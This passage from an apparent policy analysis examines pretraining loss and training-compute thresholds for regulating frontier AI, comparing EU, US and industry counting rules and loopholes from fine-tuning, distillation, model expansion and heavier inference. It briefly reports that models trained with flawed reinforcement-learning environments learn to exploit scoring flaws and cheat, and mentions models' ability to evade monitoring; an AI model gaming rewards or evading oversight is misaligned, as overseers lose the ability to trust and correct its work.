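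It is also hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on the chart of OpenAI's models: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Loss cannot reach zero, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues are not much troubled by either problem, because both concern when to slow down and they think the time has already come. They take Pachocki's remaining caveat, that loss does not measure progress made after pretraining, more seriously. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

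### How a company could raise its loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. Their example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z and the loss depends on the logarithm of that probability.

A weaker version would be enough to escape a limit. Suppose that 1 percent of the tokens in the test contain a Z, and that a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of e^−20, or about two in a billion, instead of e^−1. The average loss would rise by 0.01 × 19 = 0.19. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.95, worse than GPT-4, although it had lost hardly any useful ability.

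An auditor would notice the missing letter, but other changes are harder to judge. A company might change its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, train a model to predict several tokens at once, or add data that happens to worsen the score. Any of these might have an honest purpose, so it could be unclear whether the company was gaming the limit. Larsen and colleagues would want skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

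Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use in full. If a government later relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. Developers outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, much as MIRI would. Without that restriction, they still favour a loss limit, because even a temporary delay gives researchers time, but they rank it below other ways of slowing AI.

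### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

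| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

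Loss is still somewhat useful despite the results in the table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the heavy reinforcement learning used for o1 and o3, and the one with lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to track capability gains from pretraining fairly well but to miss those from reinforcement learning entirely. A limit on total training compute can include the operations used for reinforcement learning, as MIRI's does, but it misses gains from better pretraining methods.

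Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the pace would remain, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave in the same way. No limit was in force during those 18 months, so his data cannot show how much faster models would improve at equal loss if companies moved their staff and chips to that work.

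The second drawback Kaplan raises is manipulation, and he agrees with Larsen and colleagues about it. A company can change how it trains a model or formats the test in ways that worsen the model's loss without making the model weaker. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's view that avoiding a limit this way would cost a company almost nothing (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026).

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments that score its work. If the scoring is flawed, the model can earn rewards by exploiting the flaw and learn to cheat instead of doing the task. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of such environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed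 to some recent incidents.

Kaplan and the AI Futures Project differ on this point. Larsen and colleagues think later rules could cover the missing reinforcement learning, and that an incomplete limit is still better than none. If Kaplan is right, the limit could fail to stop progress and also make the remaining progress more dangerous. Who is right depends on how much work companies would shift and how much riskier that work is, and neither side has figures for these. Both would avoid relying on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal already mentions other measurements.

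According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would track loss along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Like Hooker, he wants several measures instead of one. But companies can assess his three additions to loss only after they have trained a model, which in MIRI's view may already be too late. Kaplan suggests combining the measures with a waiting period like the one in SB 27, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed. A company could then finish an unexpectedly capable model, but would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

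## How the counting rules decide the total

A model's compute total depends on which operations are counted as part of its training and how they are estimated. The count still looks firmer than the model's loss, which a company can worsen by changing how it trains or tests the model, because whether a chip performed an operation is a matter of fact. Two people counting honestly from the same complete records should agree to within a factor of two if the company trained an ordinary language model from scratch. If the company built the model out of other models, or trained it on text that other models wrote, one total could be many times the other unless a rule specifies what to include.

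### What Europe tells developers to count

Article 51 of the AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used in training, so a developer has to add the stages together. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release. Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

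Most of the detail on how to count compute comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. In the annex, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it asks only for the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, so one model can have two correct totals.

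Two other documents set out detailed counting rules. The *Issue Brief* comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Joint Research Centre report is by Erben and colleagues, and Ansari calls it the most technically detailed defence of compute thresholds.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count like any other | Count like any other | Count like any other |
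| Discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if other models could use it | No rule |
| Models merged into one | Count the training of all merged parts | Count all, with a shared base counted once | Count all if trained further together |
| Separate models working together | No rule | Count separately | Count separately |
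| Tolerance | 30 percent error | May leave out minor operations totalling under 20 percent | May leave out approximations totalling under 5 percent |

### Number formats, idle chips and zeros

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the bits typically lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. Hooker objects to counting operations equally regardless of how many bits they use, because using very few bits can make a model noticeably worse. But Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model performs only slightly better than a 16-bit one. Counting operations equally also prevents developers from gaming the threshold by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve their total if the law weighted operations by their bits.

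It is less clear whether integer operations count. American statutes include them, but Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations, and Hooker warned that the EU might therefore miss models trained with integers. The Commission's guidelines now tell providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision". That probably includes integer operations, though a developer could argue that they have no floating-point precision and that guidelines cannot amend the Act. The Forum avoids the problem by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

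Erben and colleagues suggest changing the 6 in the usual formula to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. On a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would cut the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24. They get the figure by comparing energy use. A standard multiplication and addition takes 7.66 picojoules, and the BitNet equivalent takes 0.20. But an addition is one operation however little electricity it takes. Multiplications are only about half of the usual total, so removing all of them would halve the count rather than divide it by 38.

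Hooker also complained that the laws did not specify whether to count what the chips could have done at full speed or what they actually did. Large training runs typically reach 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, so a count at full speed would be 1.7 to 5 times the actual figure. The Commission settles this by including the share of peak speed that the chips achieved in its chip-based estimate, described earlier. The Forum describes the same method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations and does not mention that share, so anyone who followed its description literally would overcount.

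Chip records can also include repeated work. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating a whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six for each parameter and token, which raises the total by a third. The Commission and the Forum both exclude these repeats because they don't make the model better. Anyone working from chip records therefore has to subtract the repeats, which the formula already leaves out.

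Sparsity, which means setting some of a model's parameters to zero, can lower the count without much loss of performance. Some Nvidia chips can skip two parameters in every four, and Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on the other two. Ordinary chips still multiply by the zeros. The Commission has no specific rule on whether to count those multiplications, so two accountants might reach totals that differ by up to a factor of two.

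### DeepSeek-V3 on both sides of the European line

A mixture of experts leaves room for a much bigger disagreement than sparsity does. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

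and with all parameters it gives

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is a third of the European threshold and the higher one is six times the threshold.

Only the lower figure reflects the operations that DeepSeek's chips performed. The chips were too slow to have reached the higher one. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. To perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at 6.2 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly three times its peak speed even in 8-bit arithmetic. The lower total required only 3.4 × 10^14 per second, about 17 percent of that peak.

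Hooker asked whether regulators should count the training of every expert or only of those active when someone uses the model, and recommended counting every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them. The lower figure already includes all the training each expert received, because it covers every token and different tokens go to different experts. Using 671 billion in the formula assumes that every expert processed every token.

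The Commission's annex gives a formula that uses the "total number of model parameters", but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, providers multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which gives a lower figure than the formula would. A hurried reader could mistakenly apply the formula to these designs too. Erben and colleagues tell developers more directly to count only active parameters.

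### Models made from other models

Developers can also build a mixture of experts by joining models trained separately. If a company joined ten models that each took 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10^25. They reason that joining models mostly combines abilities that already exist, but they admit that a company could exploit this rule by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission counts the training of all the weights that go into the new model, so its total for the ten models would be 10^26.

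The total can also depend on whether a developer merges several models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes three copies and trains each copy with another 2 × 10^24 on a different subject. If the company merges the copies and counts the base once, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold. If it keeps them separate and sends each question to the most suitable copy, it has three models of 8 × 10^24, all below the threshold.

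Hooker objects to treating such a group as separate models, since combined models often outperform a single one. Many products pass a request through a chain of models, or let models use tools and work with one another. Erben and colleagues reply that a group rarely has abilities that none of its members has. The Forum would count several models as one only if the developer trained them together, at least partly end to end. Under that rule, a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models.

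The Forum's test is clear enough that two people applying it would reach the same result, and the Commission should probably adopt something like it. But it would give companies a reason to keep their models separate. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that comply with the definition's wording while avoiding its purpose.

### Data that models generate

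Synthetic data can add a lot to the count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the model that generates it, and training on that token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates text for one with 10 billion, each token takes about 200 billion operations to generate and 60 billion to train on. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text, generating it all takes about 33 times as much compute as training on what remains. Synthetic data has added less in real cases. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that it took about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which the paper describes as a fairly extreme case.

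The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude data that other models could use equally well, partly because nobody can reliably tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting such data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement altogether, arguing that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part of a dataset that ends up in the final training mixture.

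The European Commission kept the requirement to count compute used to generate synthetic data, but exempted publicly accessible data, which developers may be unable to distinguish from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then train on the data too. A company that buys text generated by another firm's model may not know the model's size, which it needs to calculate the compute used to generate the text.

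Generating the data sometimes takes almost all the computation in training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. The researchers would count both, because the games depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in language models.

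All the counting rules exclude discarded runs, on the grounds that researchers learn from them but they don't become part of the model. This exemption lowers the total and is mostly clear, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule on rejected samples. A developer who generates a million samples and keeps one percent must count the compute used to generate all of them, while a developer who abandons the experiment and keeps none counts nothing.

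The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation and the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. (According to Technology's Legal Edge, the stronger model's training counts when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, but the annex excludes it.) Epoch AI argues that both kinds of training can account for much of a model's ability. Its own published estimates also exclude synthetic data, which the Commission counts, so a model listed just below 10^25 could be above the threshold under the Commission's rules.

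### When several developers train one model

Developers often release a model partway through its development, and others continue training it. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. Under that rule, a developer could fine-tune a model of 9 × 10^25 operations with another 14 percent, for a true total of 1.03 × 10^26, and the counted total would still be below the American threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53 instead counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model.

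In the EU, further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts toward the same total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model has taken 1.15 × 10^25 operations, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But neither company appears to have to notify the Commission, because the first used less than 10^25 and the second added less than a third of the first's compute.

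The Commission's draft would have covered this case by adding the two companies' compute together. The submission in the German register opposed this test, arguing that a small company could become responsible for a powerful model after a minor change, and might therefore avoid making safety improvements. It added that the second company may not know how much compute the first one used, since providers disclose the figure only to the authorities. These are fair objections to making the second company responsible, but they don't explain why no one should be responsible. The Commission could still designate the model if it found out about it.

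### How much biology makes a biological model

The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 raised a different counting problem, because whether it applied depended on the training data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of that data.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on protein sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations, which would require a report. If the developer adds slightly more ordinary text than it has sequences, the model still trains on every sequence and the run takes a little over 4 × 10^23 operations. But the threshold rises to 10^26, so the developer no longer has to report the run.

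Two people counting in good faith could disagree about whether biological data makes up more than half of a dataset. Protein models usually treat each amino acid, written as one letter, as one token, whereas an English token averages about four characters. A dataset with 60 billion amino acids and 200 billion characters of English is therefore about 55 percent biological by tokens but only 23 percent by characters. The order did not specify a unit, so the choice of unit could change the threshold that applies by a factor of a thousand.

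President Trump rescinded the order before anyone had to settle this. The EU avoids the problem by setting no fixed percentage and treating biological sequences as one of the factors the Commission considers when it designates a model.

### The margin that remains

Even where the rules on what to count are clear, providers still have to estimate the total. The Commission lets them use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, and asks them to document their assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission nevertheless wants notifications to give the total to two significant figures.

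Erben and colleagues would have narrowed the margin by requiring providers to estimate compute from both the formula and the chip records, then average the results. Suppose the formula gives 9 × 10^24 and the chip records give 1.26 × 10^25, a typical difference. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their report, which gives 1.06 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean in their annex, which gives 1.05 × 10^25. Both are above the threshold, but under the Commission's rule the provider could choose the formula and stay below it. Requiring both estimates would add little work for a large developer, which needs the same figures to plan the run and pay for the chips, and the regulator could use a wide gap between them to decide where to ask questions.

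## How a model gains capability without adding to its count

Developers can also make a model more capable with very little extra training, or with computation after training ends, which isn't counted in the total. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos examined four such methods as possible loopholes and proposed a patch for each. Their estimates come from published experiments designed for other purposes.

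| Route | Estimated effect | Proposed patch | Evidence behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement at 14.4 percent of the original compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent | A scaling study from 2022 |
| Reuse of earlier models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover models with a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Mostly small language models and game-playing agents |
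| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent less training compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | Mostly models with under a billion parameters |
| Heavier inference | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it | Mostly mathematics and coding tests |

### A common unit for improvements after training

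A web browser and a better prompt improve a model in different ways, which makes their effects hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = training compute an unimproved model would need for the same score ÷ training compute of the improved model

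"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task in steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques raised scores as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would, and some as much as training with more than 20 times. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, would score as well as an unimproved model trained with 10^26.

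But a gain measured on one test may not carry over to another. A browser helps a model look up facts but may do little for its algebra. A regulator also can't multiply the gains from two techniques, since both may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and Villalobos co-wrote both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier.

### Fine-tuning and the 15 percent rule

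Because Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether to count fine-tuning, a developer could have trained a model to just below 10^26 operations, continued training it on general text, and called the second stage fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference to general ability. They did not want to count every operation, because developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer, and it typically takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. There were also far too many modified models for a regulator to follow. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

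They used data from DeepMind's 2022 study of scaling, which introduced a model called Chinchilla. They put the random variation in loss at about 1 percent, so they needed a fall of about 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that a model had improved. They took loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, which gives

compute needed ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15 percent.

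The calculation seems to misapply the exponent, 0.15, which in DeepMind's fitted equation describes only the part of the loss that training can remove. The rest, about 1.69, remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The equation puts Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.94, so only 0.25 is removable. Cutting the total by 2 percent means removing nearly a sixth of that 0.25, which takes about three times the original compute.

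By that reasoning 15 percent is far too low, but for particular skills it may be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos plot results for three families of fine-tuned models from 2021 and 2022, including Minerva, Google's mathematics model. Each family improved with fine-tuning that took less than a tenth of the original compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. A developer could use any of these methods without reaching the 15 percent line, even if the new skill were dangerous.

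The rule would at least spare small developers. To exceed 15 percent and also push a model past the American threshold, a developer would have to use at least 1.3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning. At Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, that would cost about $13 million.

### One fine-tuned model under four rules

Suppose a model takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train and someone fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold of 10^25. Whether anyone has to notify a regulator depends on how the rule treats fine-tuning.

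| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning does not count | 9 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| Fine-tuning counts above 15 percent | 2 ÷ 9 is 22 percent, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 | Above the threshold |
| EU cumulative rule, original provider does the fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above the threshold |
| EU one-third rule, another company does the fine-tuning | 2 × 10^24 is less than a third of 9 × 10^24 | Neither company has to notify |

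The last two rows describe the same model and differ only in which company does the work. The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat it as an indication rather than a fixed test. The Commission made the limit relative to the original compute because a larger model takes more operations to process each example. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but cites no experiment showing that the change becomes significant at one-third.

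*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It suggests comparing the two models' abilities and individual answers, or using the amount of fine-tuning as an easier substitute once experiments have shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour. It leaves the numerical limit to policymakers.

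The Commission's draft rule added the two companies' compute together, but it would have covered the example only if the second company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, how much compute the first had used. According to the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), nobody would otherwise have assessed the finished model for systemic risk.

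Under the final rule, if the second company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. In the example, the second company would exceed that limit sixtyfold and take on the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, such as documenting its changes. Oddly, it would no longer have those duties if it learned the original figure.

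Several companies could also modify the model in turn. If each adds 30 percent to the compute of the version it receives, the total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, then 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25. Each company stays below a third if "original model" means the version it received, but the guidelines don't make clear whether it does. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this problem by applying their 15 percent limit to all fine-tuning combined.

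The one-third rule will never affect most companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article, proposes a hybrid legal test for deciding which modifications are substantial.

### Learning from an earlier model

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher, with two reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which may eventually surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to train a new one faster than they could from scratch. All three let a developer benefit from computation already used to train another model, but a threshold that counts only the new model's own training compute excludes that earlier computation.

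Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of a tenfold saving combines different measurements. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but a smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train. MiniMA used 50 times less compute than the model it learned from, but Pistillo and Villalobos don't say whether it was equally capable.

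The estimates for reinforcement learning compare performance more directly. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation gave a saving of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. These were game-playing agents, not general-purpose models. In the only chart of distilled language models in Pistillo and Villalobos, the best students reached the same performance with 60 percent less compute, a saving of 2.5 times.

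More recent results suggest that distillation can transfer some skills with very little compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model scored 47 percent.

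Alibaba had trained its 32.5-billion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes 3.5 × 10^24 operations. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student saw each twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.05 percent of the original compute. That is far too little to count under either the 15 percent rule or the one-third rule. However, mathematics is an especially favourable case, because a developer can check the final answers and discard incorrect examples.

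Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below Europe's current threshold of 10^25, so the first option would not cover its students there. The second would cover the 32-billion-parameter student, whose total is above 10^24, but it would also cover other companies that use distillation only to make a modest model cheaper to run.

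Counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total is difficult when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. The law would also have to specify how much a model must learn from another to count as its student. Much of the public text that developers now collect comes from AI models, so almost any new model has learned something from an older one.

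The European guidelines adopt neither patch, since they count a teacher's writing of private data but not its training. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. It writes 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens used to train a student with 30 billion parameters:

student's training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24

teacher's writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23

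The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. Even if the teacher generated all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

A company might also train a teacher model above the threshold and never release it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. Whether this works depends on whether regulators check models kept inside a company. Under the European guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product. Using the teacher to generate training data for a commercial student model might qualify, but the guidelines do not give that example.

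### Growing a small model into a larger one

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method.

The highest figure comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 39.2 percent on a small version of BERT and 59.9 percent on a small GPT model. Another method saved 44.7 percent on BERT but only 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium, a larger model with about 350 million parameters. These models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those the laws are meant to cover, so the figures are weak evidence of what expansion would save on a frontier model.

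Expansion creates two problems for a compute threshold. The first is that the developer might leave the original model's training out of the count. A clear counting rule, such as the European one for existing weights, can prevent this. Under such a rule, a company that trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 operations, expands it and trains it with another 5 × 10^24 has to report 1.1 × 10^25.

The other problem remains even when the developer counts all the computation, because the expanded model needed less of it than an ordinary model of the same capability. With a 50 percent saving, it would be as capable at 5 × 10^25 operations as an ordinary model at 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to allow for a 76 percent saving. The equivalent European figures are one-tenth of these.

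Any single correction would be wrong for many models. If expansion saves only 20 percent of training compute, an expanded model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is equivalent to an ordinary one trained with 7.5 × 10^25. The expanded model would exceed the adjusted threshold of 5 × 10^25, whereas an equally capable model trained from scratch would stay below the normal threshold. Expansion is also one of many ways to train more efficiently, and a regulator who corrects for it would have to explain why a better optimiser or cleaner data gets no correction.

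### Spending more computation on each answer

A model can produce a thousand answers to a problem instead of one, and a program can then pick the best. The model can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both methods use more inference compute without adding to the model's training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for inference can improve a model about as much as using 100 times as much for training. Gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and code, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can match 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. In one of their charts, taking ten times as many samples in a mathematics test helps about as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, a thousand times as many samples would help as much as 125 times the training compute (5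 × 5 × 5).

These estimates come mainly from mathematics and coding, where a program can often identify the correct answer by running the code or checking a result. Someone planning a biological experiment has no such quick check, and generating a thousand suggestions helps little if nobody can tell which one works.

Replacing training with inference also takes more compute overall if a company has many users. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations and uses a thousand times the normal inference to match a model trained with 10^26. It saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training. With the usual proportions of parameters to training data, a normal 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^14 operations from the smaller model and 1.8 × 10^15 from the larger one. With a thousand times the inference, the smaller model needs 1.8 × 10^17 operations per answer, a hundred times as many as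 the larger one. The extra inference would cancel out the saving in training after about 550 million answers.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a popular chatbot would use up the saving within hours. A company that wanted only a few thousand very good answers, perhaps for its own research, would keep most of it. The route is therefore most attractive to people with a few valuable problems to solve, who could include someone planning a serious attack.

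### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI had just released o1 when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their paper, and they mention it in a footnote as a sign that inference might matter more in future. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. It reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. With 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring method to choose among them, o1 reached 93 percent. In Kaplan's comparison, described earlier, the two models have the same pretraining loss.

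Most of that improvement came before OpenAI used repeated sampling. Reinforcement learning is part of training, and the European rule and California's SB 53 both count the compute used for it. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations for each stage, the model would exceed the European threshold under a cumulative count, but a law that counted only pretraining would include just half the total.

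Reinforcement learning is therefore a loophole only where a law does not count its compute. If the law counts it, what matters is how much capability each operation adds. Ivanov's comparison of open models at equal pretraining loss does not settle this because it did not hold total training compute constant. Some of the improvement may have come from operations that a cumulative threshold would count.

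Ansari goes further, writing that inference, scaffolding and compression make it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But he offers his example, in which inference cuts the training needed from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, as a possibility and not a new measurement. It is the same hundredfold reduction that Pistillo and Villalobos estimated. Their estimates also rest largely on models that produced many separate answers, and may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

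### Why inference is hard to include in a training threshold

The European threshold, the former American order and Britain's voluntary code all leave inference out, according to Ansari. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses 10^11 for inference. If the developer raises this to 10^15, they multiply the training figure by 100, which gives 10^26 and puts the model above the European threshold. (They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

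The proposed patch defines inference compute per request, but its baseline of 10^11 operations is roughly what a model trained with 10^24 operations uses for a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer takes more than 10^14 operations, over 1,000 times the baseline. Applied literally, the patch would treat almost every chatbot trained with 10^24 operations as a 10^26 model. A workable version would have to compare the extra inference with the compute used for a normal answer to the same kind of question.

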